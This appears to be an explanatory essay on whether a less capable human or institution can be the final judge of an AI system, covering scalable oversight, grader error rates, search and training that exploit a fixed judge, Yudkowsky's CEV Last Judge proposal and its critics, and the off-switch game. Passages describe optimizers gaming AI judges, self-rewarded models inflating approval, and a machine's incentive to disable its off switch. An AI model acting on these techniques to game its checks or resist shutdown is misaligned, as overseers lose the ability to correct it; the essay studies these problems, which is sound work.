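# Can a human or institution serve as the final judge of a more capable AI system?

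## What a final judge must do, and how it can be weaker than the system it judges

In AI safety, a final judge is the person, group, institution or program that approves or rejects what an AI system proposes and cannot be overruled. The proposal may be an action, a plan, an answer, a piece of software or a set of values. An overseer is anyone who evaluates an AI system's behaviour, whether or not they have the final say. For example, a safety team that writes a report for a company's board is an overseer, and the board is the final judge if no court or minister can reverse its decision.

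The judge may be far less capable than the system it judges. Research on how to evaluate a system accurately despite this gap is called scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats their definition. The overseer must work with far fewer resources than the system and, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), without being able to reproduce its reasoning. Most of these methods are still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits*, published in October 2026, reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

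Suppose an AI system proposes releasing a genetically altered mosquito that would wipe out the species that carry malaria. The judge may have to decide whether a statement is true, such as the claim that the altered gene cannot spread to other insects. It may have to decide whether an action is safe, which requires predicting what the release would do and deciding which harms people will tolerate. Or it may have to decide whether the values behind the plan are right, including whether people may exterminate a species at all. Whether the gene can spread doesn't depend on what the judge thinks, but people who agree on every fact about mosquitoes can still disagree about whether exterminating a species is acceptable.

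A more capable system has an obvious advantage on the question of the gene and a much less obvious one on the question of the extinction. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that, in software projects, an AI agent that predicts the results of a choice more accurately than the engineers does not gain the right to make that choice for them. This is a reason to let people make the final decision, but not a reason to expect them to decide well. A judge with good values who relies on the system's forecast can still reach a terrible verdict.

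Having the final say does not by itself amount to real oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe automated processes in which a person ticks a box to approve what the computer has already decided, and nobody designed the process to respect that person's judgement. They argue that real oversight requires the ability to detect failures, and therefore some understanding of the system. How far a judge can fall short of that understanding depends on what the judge lacks.

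### Less computation, a shorter program, less information

A judge can be weaker than the system it judges because it can do less computation. An accountant with one free afternoon, for example, cannot repeat the work of a system that picked one tax plan from a billion. Computer scientists describe such gaps with computational complexity, which is how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

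A judge can also be a simpler object than the system. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or behaviour, and running time does not enter into it. A Sudoku checker of twenty lines may judge solutions from a neural network with billions of parameters. Here "simpler" and "slower" come apart. A list of a million random telephone numbers has high algorithmic complexity, since no short program reproduces it, yet finding a number in it takes almost no computation. The reverse case appears in Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*: a short program can try every possible proof of 1,000 symbols, one after another, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. So a judge with a short program may be a fast or a slow one. (Algorithmic complexity also sets limits of its own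 on what a simple program can prove about a more complicated one.)

A judge can also be weaker than the system because it has less information. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to determine which laws a company has violated from hundreds of pages of its records. A lawyer who sees only the model's two-page answer may reason better than the model but cannot work out what the rest of the records say without reading them.

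### Why checking can be easier than finding

A weak judge can have a chance because judging an answer often takes much less work than producing it. The plain way to factor 8051 by hand is to divide it by each prime in turn until one works, which happens at 83, the twenty-third prime. (Anyone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² gets there sooner.) Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication.

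The gap between multiplying and factoring widens as the numbers grow. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. The fastest known factoring method for ordinary computers takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, according to Aaronson. There are numbers of around 400 digits that nobody is likely to factor with current equipment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

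A logic puzzle with 100 yes/no variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is yes or B is no", has 2^100 candidate answers, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Good solving programs are far faster on many practical puzzles, but nobody has a method that is fast on all puzzles of this kind. Yet a person can check any one candidate by going through the list of conditions.

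P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (n², for example, but not 2^n). NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The factor 83 certifies that 8051 is not prime, and a working assignment certifies that the puzzle has a solution. Every problem in P is also in NP. It is not known whether NP contains any other problems, but Aaronson says essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that it does. If it did not, anyone who could check such answers efficiently could also find them efficiently, and the judge would hardly need the AI system.

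Some questions have no known short certificate. Suppose the system reports that the logic puzzle has no solution. The obvious proof is a list of 2^100 failures, and most specialists believe that no short certificate exists for such claims in general. Factoring is an exception. To show that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 82, it is enough to show that 8051 = 83 × 97 and that both factors are prime, because a number has only one prime factorization.

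This matters for judges because safety claims tend to cover every possible input, and the system may have no short argument for such a claim that a judge could check. One demonstration is enough to show that a program deletes the user's files when the date is 29 February, but not to show that no input makes it delete them. Questions about who can force a win in a long game seem harder still. They belong to a class called PSPACE, which matters in the theory of debate between AI systems.

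Efficient checking also requires a specification, an exact statement of what an acceptable proposal must satisfy. Everyone agrees on what a factor is, but nobody has written a corresponding definition for a safe plan, let alone for the right values. The distinction between P and NP doesn't help a judge who cannot specify what to check.

### Accepting the bad and refusing the good

A judge is sound if it does not accept unacceptable proposals, or accepts them only with a small stated probability. It is complete if it accepts acceptable proposals that the system defends properly. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a judge that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

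An AI program that grades mathematics can accept wrong answers at a very different rate from the rate at which it rejects right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measurements in which one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another grader, on a different test, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

How sure a final judge should be before accepting a proposal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a good proposal brings a benefit B, a bad one does harm C, and refusal brings neither, the judge should accept only when the probability that the proposal is good exceeds C/(B + C). With harm eight times the benefit, that is 89%. With harm a million times the benefit, as with a proposal that might end in an irreversible disaster, the judge must be almost certain. But wrong refusals can also do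 harm. People can die because a judge refused a vaccine, and an institution that refuses nearly everything gives people a motive to bypass it.

More checking can make a judge less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a person checking whether a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers) is correct. If the person redoes the whole multiplication, which the paper assumes they do without error 93.8% of the time, a false claim has up to a 6.2% chance of passing. The person can instead run five short randomized tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. This lowers a false claim's chance of passing to at most 3.3%, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim also drops, from 93.8% to 91.1%, because the person or the AI system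 can make a mistake in any of the five rounds. In another of the paper's examples, two to eleven checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, but with twelve the guarantee for true claims fails. The reliability figures are assumed, not measured on people, so the examples show only how the trade-off works.

A weaker judge needs tests whose chance of exposing a false claim does not depend on how cleverly the system argues. These tests meet that need because the judge draws them at random. The guarantee does not hold for questions that the system can influence.

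### Search against a fixed judge

A judge must be sounder if the system can try more than once. If a judge passes one in 1,000 bad proposals, which is far better than the graders above, the chance that it passes at least one of N bad proposals is 1 − 0.999^N. That is about 63% for 1,000 proposals and 99.3% for 5,000. A judge that passes one in a million reaches 63% only after a million bad proposals, but a program may be able to judge that many quickly.

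This arithmetic assumes that each proposal has the same one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, whatever happened to the rest. A thousand near-copies of one proposal will mostly pass or fail together, so the chance that any gets through may be much lower than 63%. But a system that learns from each refusal, or knows the judge's habits, needs far fewer than 1,000 attempts. The judge's error rate on ordinary proposals is a poor guide to its error rate on proposals chosen to get past it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that empty answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, got past one older model, Llama-3-70B, about 80% of the time on average.

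The worth of a "yes" also depends on how many good proposals there are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the formula for a judge that accepts every good proposal and a fraction ε of the bad ones. If a fraction α of all proposals are good, the share of accepted proposals that are bad is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If ε is one in 1,000 and half the proposals are good, about 0.1% of the accepted ones are bad. If only one proposal in 1,000 is good, half of the accepted ones are bad. The judge is the same in both cases, but the second problem is harder, and people would most want the AI system's help with hard problems.

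Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in code. Models wrote at least 200 programs for each task in a standard set, and the set's automatic tests served as the judge. Programs that passed were then run on a much fuller set of hidden tests. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often, and some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by a strong one even with unlimited retries. Retrying produces more passing programs but doesn't lower the share of them that are wrong. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The paper exempts proof checkers, because retrying does no harm when the judge never accepts a wrong answer.

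Training can be a search of the same sort. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a language model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Over many rounds, training then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If some wrong answers score well, the adjustments lead towards them, even if nobody intends any deception. Unlike blind guessing, each round builds on earlier successes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimizer that found, without any hint, that its AI judge was sensitive to certain keywords. Copying the judge's phrasing was an easier way to score well than being precise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews the same failure in methods that change a model's weights, pick the best of many samples or rewrite a prompt.

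Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's approval of its own answers can exceed their accuracy. A small model answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. It was then trained with its own verdicts on those answers as the reward. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The inflation disappeared when the reward was true correctness instead. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small for a model that is nearly always right.

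Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, three judges that each err once in 1,000 would all pass the same bad proposal only once in a billion times. But when Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three different model families, 55% of the answers passed all three. Judges that rely on how plausible an answer looks tend to accept the same wrong answers.

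Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the proposed one did work, cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its rate of false acceptances cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. That limit was 7% in the experiment because the judge could solve nearly all the problems, but the method gives no such protection when the judge cannot solve them.

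## The Last Judge in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Nobody has a list of correct values to check an AI system's values against. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, proposed another source of values in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He proposed that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, should get its values by predicting what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He also asked whether someone, whom he called the Last Judge, should look at the predicted result before the system acts and have the power to stop the system.

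### Decision and volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would want under better conditions than his present ones.

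The boxes are an easy case because Fred needs to learn only one fact. Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want a superintelligence's code to look like. Fred would need years of teaching, which would overturn many of his beliefs, and chance events along the way could lead him to write quite different programs. Today's Fred might not recognize the person he would become. Still, some of his present wishes are already relevant. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips.

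Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so programmers must define an extrapolation procedure that derives it from facts about the person's mind and the world. That procedure can be faulty. Yudkowsky gives the example of one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and treats the waving of its leaves as his wishes. Anyone would reject that, but a judge would find it harder to reject a faulty procedure whose output sounds like Fred.

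Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to all of humankind. It is what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, to the extent that those wishes agree. The diamond example shows the effect of knowing more. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler way after another week's thought.

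The clause about "the people we wished we were" deals with conflicts within one person. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The clause about having "grown up farther together" requires the procedure to predict also how people would influence one another, since nobody's values develop in isolation.

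The remaining clauses cover how to combine people's wishes. Where the extrapolations diverge because humanity has not yet made some choice, the system should leave the options open. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement is not decided by majority vote. People's extrapolated wishes also determine which of their desires should count, and may change the procedure or replace it. Yudkowsky therefore regards CEV as a starting point for asking what people would want to run in its place, which means that a judge who approves CEV approves a process that may lead to its own replacement.

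### Spread, muddle and distance

Spread and muddle are two of the three ways Yudkowsky says an extrapolation can become less dependable. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best possible prediction is a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. People would readily agree with a short-distance volition once they heard the explanation. A medium-distance volition would seem obvious, but only after long education and argument. A long-distance volition is incomprehensible to the present person. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from finding it outrageous, because an outraged person at least understands the proposal.

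How a judge can check a volition depends on its distance. The judge can test a short-distance volition by listening to the explanation, and a medium-distance one, in principle, by studying for some years. Neither method works at long distance, where the judge can't tell a wise but incomprehensible answer from one produced by a faulty procedure. Yudkowsky writes that he can imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but that he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. The judge then has to shift from examining the outcome to examining the reasons for trusting the procedure.

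Yudkowsky suggests that distant extrapolations should have more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the paper, he drops the rule from the required starting procedure and treats it as something people might choose afterwards, because a built-in bias towards compromise could be hard to remove.

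Yudkowsky keeps a different safeguard. If spread and muddle are too great, the system should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. This catches confused answers, but it would let through an answer that is clear, confident and widely shared even if humans could not understand it.

### One bit from 1800

CEV might work exactly as its programmers designed it and still harm people. The programmers could look at the predicted outcome before irrevocably starting the system, or they could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at it and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

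Yudkowsky objects that the past would then have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 judging the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. Others would be appalled that the federal government had forced the question on every state. He concludes that something about any good future is guaranteed to horrify the people of today, because it will reflect moral progress they haven't made.

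If good futures horrify the judge nearly as often as bad ones, the judge's horror is poor evidence that a future is bad. Suppose 95% of good futures and 99% of bad ones would horrify the judge. If a future initially seemed equally likely to be good or bad, learning that it horrified the judge should raise the probability that it is bad only from 50% to 51%. A judge who stops every horrifying future is therefore fairly sound but very far from complete.

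The example is a weaker objection to a Last Judge when the system has gone badly wrong. An American of 1800 would correctly reject a solar system full of paperclips, as Fred would, and moral progress gives no reason to doubt that verdict. A Last Judge is better able to notice that humanity is gone than to decide whether a surviving society lives rightly.

Yudkowsky gives a case that falls between the two. Some of his readers wanted the AI to extrapolate each person separately and grant each their own wish. But he points out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so extrapolating the baby alone might turn it into a strange super-infant that its parents could never know. He imagines the Last Judge watching the bereft parents and reading wise-sounding philosophical justifications for what had happened to their children, and then having to decide whether this was a reason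 to shut down the AI. He does not expect such a future, but he admits that he would get at least one of ten such questions wrong.

He also states a general safety rule: trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". Under this rule, nobody should start the system irrevocably until they have verified that it is much better than its programmers at checking whether such a system works sensibly. A system that passes is therefore better than its programmers at the judge's job, and probably better than the judge too. A less accurate judge may still be worth having if it makes different mistakes from the system, a question that the off-switch game formalizes.

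Yudkowsky left open whether a Last Judge was needed. He thought a finished theory of safe AI would determine what verification was necessary and sufficient, and he warned that a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely. He relied more on an escape hatch inside CEV. If people's extrapolated selves did not want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself or shut down in an orderly way. But this works only if the extrapolation is accurate. A procedure that misrepresents what people want may also misrepresent whether they object, and only an outside check can catch that error.

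### The Greeks who looked and the Greeks who didn't

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example set in ancient Greece. Greeks who programmed a superintelligence with their own values would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. If they are modest enough to build CEV instead, but peek at the result, they will be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths and may throw away a good future. If they virtuously refuse to peek, an unnoticed error in their program may lead the superintelligence to turn their world into paperclips.

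Arbital describes the Last Judge as a trade-off between safety and moral hazard. Looking at the output lets programmers find errors, but it also tempts them to override any result they dislike, which would defeat the purpose of asking what humanity wants.

Looking at the result may also lose the project support. Arbital compares CEV with an agreement between two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a compromise. Both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability, and they would accept it more easily before it had given its answer. People who disagree about the future could likewise agree on CEV while none of them knew whom the result would disappoint. If someone looks and word gets out, those who would be disappointed have a reason to demand a different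 procedure.

Looking at the simulated future could endanger the judge, since it might contain things that act directly on a human mind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of rotating spiral patterns that hack a brain, and says that an extrapolation must separate valid arguments from those that merely change people's minds. A human judge has no such filter, so if seeing the outcome has altered the judge's mind, a verdict of "proceed" is not evidence that the outcome is good, even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

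Arbital's suggested compromise is a single volunteer who sees the output and returns 1 or 0. If the answer is 0, the programmers must learn nothing else, so entering 0 might set off explosives in the volunteer's room. This would prevent leaks, but refusing would also kill the judge, which gives a hesitant judge a strong reason to approve.

The judge is limited to one bit to prevent them from designing the future, but the limit works only if they vote once. A judge who can keep refusing while the programmers produce new versions can hold out for a favourite, and picking one version out of 1,024 conveys ten bits. Repeated attempts also weaken the check. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries to define CEV, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. The same thing happened with the language models that retried until their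 programs passed a fixed set of tests.

### A vote by the contributors' extrapolated selves

A procedure could be free of errors and still give a result that its builders would find monstrous. Arbital supposes that 90% of people, however well anyone extrapolated them, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. The builders belong to the other 10%. They don't want to rule the world, but they don't want to have built this one either. A human Last Judge could stop it, with all the temptations that come with looking. Arbital proposes giving the veto to an extrapolation of the people who contributed to the project:

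1. The AI system extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out the resulting plan without acting on it.
2. It extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by their contributions, and predicts whether they would approve the plan. They can vote only yes or no, and cannot amend it.
3. If they would approve, the system carries out the plan.
4. If they would reject it, the system extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had the power to.
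5. The contributors' extrapolation votes on this fallback plan. If they would approve, the system carries it out.
6. If they would reject the fallback as well, the system shuts down safely and people think again.

The weights might combine what each contributor did with what each could reasonably have expected to achieve. No living person sees the outcome, so nobody is tempted by it and nothing in it can damage the judge's mind. Arbital also argues that people whose selfish parts the fallback throws out cannot complain that somebody acted unilaterally against them, because those parts would have acted unilaterally too.

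The procedure works only if the extrapolated people do not think strategically about the votes. Suppose the majority's extrapolated selves want a million artificial slaves each but know that a veto is coming. They could instead ask for the largest number that the contributors would tolerate, and the veto would then change the plan without anyone using it. In Arbital's version, the system therefore deletes any worry about the veto or the fallback and extrapolates these people as if they had never had it.

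The contributors have the opposite temptation, to reject an acceptable plan in the hope of a better one. Suppose that on some scale they value everyone's plan at 80, the fallback at 90 and a fresh start on the project at 95, and find anything below 20 intolerable. If they can think about the alternatives, they will reject the first plan and then the fallback, although both are far above 20. They would then be using a power meant for preventing disasters to get the future they like best. So the system deletes the thought that a later option might be better, and the contributors judge only whether the plan is too horrible to allow.

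These deletions are hard to specify. A judge often calls an outcome terrible because something much better was available, and a program would have to distinguish strategic comparisons of this kind from those that belong to an honest verdict. The program would also be consulting people after removing some of their actual thoughts, and it would use the same kind of extrapolation to produce both the plan and the judge.

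### When the judge is no longer Steve

Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, had already found a serious flaw in a related idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed settling conflicts between values by having simulated delegates bargain in a parliament. In the original version, each delegate's bargaining position came from a lottery in which anyone might become dictator. Suppose 1% of people would, as dictators, create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth at most

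0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. The other 99% would do better to hand over all the resources in return for a promise that there will be no hell. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this as reason enough to drop the lottery. Anyone who could not reliably see the problem, he wrote, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

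In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg considers giving the off switch to an extrapolated person. He does not object to such a judge, but argues that having one makes it no less urgent to work out which goal to give a superintelligence. The judge may contain a programming error, or a reckless team may remove it. Even a sensible team might conclude that the judge was broken and disable it, if it kept refusing and they feared that a rival was about to launch something worse.

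His main argument concerns a judge that works exactly as designed. A team extrapolates Steve and gives the resulting mind a veto over the plan. The team doesn't know that its procedure rests on a false assumption about what kind of thing a human mind is. The procedure takes the details of Steve's neurons and produces a highly intelligent mind that is not an improved Steve. This mind understands everything that has happened, including that it does not come from a human being, so it feels deeply uncomfortable about interfering with anything humans have started. It approves the plan even though it sees that the plan will be terrible for Steve.

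Nobody else objects. Steve does not understand the flaw, or he would not have joined the project. The AI system understands it fully, but the flawed definitions determine its goal, so it has no reason to correct them. The story is contrived, and Cederborg does not estimate how likely such a case is. But it shows that a judge can know everything relevant, in a system with no programming errors, and still fail to protect the person it supposedly represents.

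One obvious remedy, accepting only an extrapolated mind that approves of the procedure that produced it, can select the wrong mind. Cederborg gives the example of a mind called Dave, who approves of an extrapolation procedure if and only if its result is Dave, so he always passes this test. Suppose that any reasonable extrapolation of Steve would object to the test because it favours minds like Dave. If four candidate procedures produce reasonable versions of Steve and a fifth produces Dave, the test eliminates the first four and leaves Dave to represent Steve.

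The test does more harm when the judge and the plan share a flaw. In CEV both come from extrapolating people, so a single false assumption can make both wrong. An extrapolated mind that recognized the false assumption would reject both the plan and the extrapolation procedure, so the test would remove that mind and leave only those that cannot see the problem. Even without the test, the contributors' vote is vulnerable to shared flaws, because a procedure that extrapolates humanity incorrectly is likely to make the same mistake with the contributors. Zhou's language-model judges had a milder version of this weakness, as judges from different model families often passed the same wrong answers.

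Extrapolating further, until the judge sees the problem, may not help. Cederborg argues that no extrapolation distance is objectively correct, and that many errors in the starting assumptions grow more severe as the distance increases. The insight needed to see the problem might also leave the judge with views that the original person finds incomprehensible. So a designer who stops extrapolating before that point has not obviously done anything wrong.

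Cederborg compares an extrapolated judge to a seat belt, which is useful unless the driver believes it prevents every injury. He also compares it to brakes, which could let a driver avoid every crash and arrive somewhere far worse than a crash. A judge that catches malfunctions might help a team hit a target worse than extinction when the project would otherwise have failed harmlessly. The team could also require approval from a present-day human judge, who does not depend on the extrapolation. Bad plans would then pass less often, but a human as easily horrified as an American of 1800 would also reject almost all good plans.

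### Can anyone be a fully informed adviser?

Philosophers had argued about idealized judges long before anyone proposed to program one. Many have held that what is good for people is what they would want if they were fully informed. Shemmer (2011) examines Peter Railton's version of this view in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. In Railton's version, what is good for you is what your fully informed self, acting as an ideal adviser, would want your actual self to want. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable.

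David Sobel mainly questions how one mind could compare all the lives a person might lead. He argues that some lives can only be appreciated by living them, and that living one may make it impossible to experience another without bias. The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who suddenly remembered a thousand lives would see each one differently from the person who lived it, and might go mad.

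Sobel also worries that the informed self may give different advice at different times, with no obvious way to decide which advice should count. He adds that an informed self used to a far better life might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and advise death.

Yudkowsky answered some of this in the online discussion of *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*. He would let the many versions of a person negotiate in a simulated parliament. Another commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when few people accept it as the final answer to conflicts between persons. Yudkowsky also denied that the adviser must take on the outlook of every life. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he did not want that opinion to count in heroin's favour. He wanted his present values to judge the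 addict's life. He thought the advice to die came from the human habit of feeling losses more strongly than gains, which an extrapolation would have to correct anyway. A different commenter said that an adviser so far above the ordinary person would naturally recommend raising that person to the same level.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step and identifies its weak premise as the requirement that the adviser never err. Without that premise, an adviser may have incomplete knowledge and sometimes contradict itself, as good human advisers do. Gwern adds that hardly any moral theory could satisfy a requirement of infallibility. This is a good defense of a theory of well-being, but a final judge who decides once and irrevocably also needs a low error rate, and nobody has measured the error rate of an idealized person.

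Sobel later became more hopeful. Ben Bramble's review of *From Valuing to Value* discusses a postscript in which Sobel suggested that an adviser might compare possible futures two at a time, without holding them all in one mind. Sobel also suggested looking at a single life by itself and finding, say, that it satisfies 74% of the person's preferences. Bramble doubts both proposals. He does not believe that pairwise comparisons would add up to a reasonably detailed ranking, and he asks how people's preferences about their own lives can carry authority if they know little about the alternatives.

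A Last Judge only has to decide whether one future may go ahead, not rank all possible lives, so part of Sobel's objection doesn't apply. But Bramble's second doubt applies to the contributors' vote. The system deletes thoughts about better alternatives, so the contributors judge one future in isolation, and Bramble thinks such judgments are poorly informed.

Connie Rosati, another philosopher, argued that people may have no reason to care what their ideal adviser wants. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like them to. Rosati also doubted that the adviser could have any view of its own. To appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity, it would have to be so changeable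 that no stable personality remained to prefer either. Norlin replies that this objection affects only advisers who know everything about the options. It would not apply to one who knows as much as the actual person is capable of knowing, which is an argument for keeping the distance between person and adviser short.

Yonatan Shemmer describes an informed self who converts to a religion and now wants the actual person to convert too. The information permits the conversion but does not require it. Shemmer argues that advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the actual person could reasonably trust, and that otherwise it becomes an imposition. On this standard, a judge need not personally understand a distant volition, but a trustworthy intermediary must be able to.

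### Who approves the procedure?

Each of these judges depends on a choice about how to idealize a person. The philosopher David Enoch has asked what could justify that choice, using the example of a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a failing battery could never make it wrong. Similarly, if an idealized judge merely detects what is right, people can at least ask whether it detects well, but if its verdict makes something right, no independent fact could reveal a fault in the procedure.

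Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that better information lets people respond to what the options are really like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester varies the order of the flavours and has them cleanse their palate between tastings. The tester can do this with no idea which flavour ought to win.

That is a good reason to tell Fred where the diamond is, but it gives less guidance on how long he should reflect, which of his desires should control the others, or whose arguments he should hear. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith lists several candidates for the ideal conditions, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, and the outcome of a long process of argument or voting. These could turn the same person into different judges. King, reviewing *From Valuing to Value*, notices that Sobel defends the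 reasons for idealizing in one chapter but is pessimistic in another about specifying the ideal conditions.

Suppose the programmers choose a procedure E and use it to turn Steve into a judge. Somebody has to decide whether E was a good choice. Steve as he is now does not understand E well enough. An idealized Steve might, but some procedure must produce him. If that procedure is E, the judge approving E is a product of E, as with Dave. If it is a different procedure, somebody has to approve that one, which raises the same problem. Cederborg calls it circular to ask what an idealized Steve would say.

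Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2004. He wrote that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and that the programmers would have to build a satisfactory first procedure before it could find a better one. He thought they could work on it for years and did not need to get it exactly right. He accepted that different first procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and he was content with any that gave people a good place to live. But a final procedure that is best by its own standard need not give people a good place to live, so they still need another way to tell which first procedures are satisfactory.

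Whoever programs an extrapolation must turn "knew more" and "thought faster" into exact instructions before any extrapolated person exists to be consulted. In the discussion of *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, Yudkowsky compares the task to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make wise and well-informed moves is useless, but a rule defining which positions count as wins gives it something to compute. Because these instructions must come first, the regress ends with ordinary people, whether or not they have the right to decide for those who come later.

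Those people could test a procedure over short distances. For example, they could have it predict what volunteers will want after a year of study, seal the prediction, and ask the volunteers when the year is over. The volunteers could confirm or reject the prediction themselves, as Fred can by opening the box. Success would be evidence for predictions of that kind. But no one can run the test on a volition that would take centuries to reach, or that no living person could understand. For those, the people who approve the procedure must assume that it stays accurate far beyond the range they tested.

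## The off-switch game: when a fallible human veto is worth having

A veto is useless if the machine can disable it, and almost any goal gives a machine a reason to do so. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot's only objective is to do what is good for a human, but it is not certain what that is.

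### Acting, waiting and switching off

The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, which bypasses the human and yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0). The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

Without the human, the robot would choose the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over the possible values. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

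E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting unchecked is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, so a robot on its own should do nothing and get 0. A perfect judge allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, which is worth 0.9 on average.

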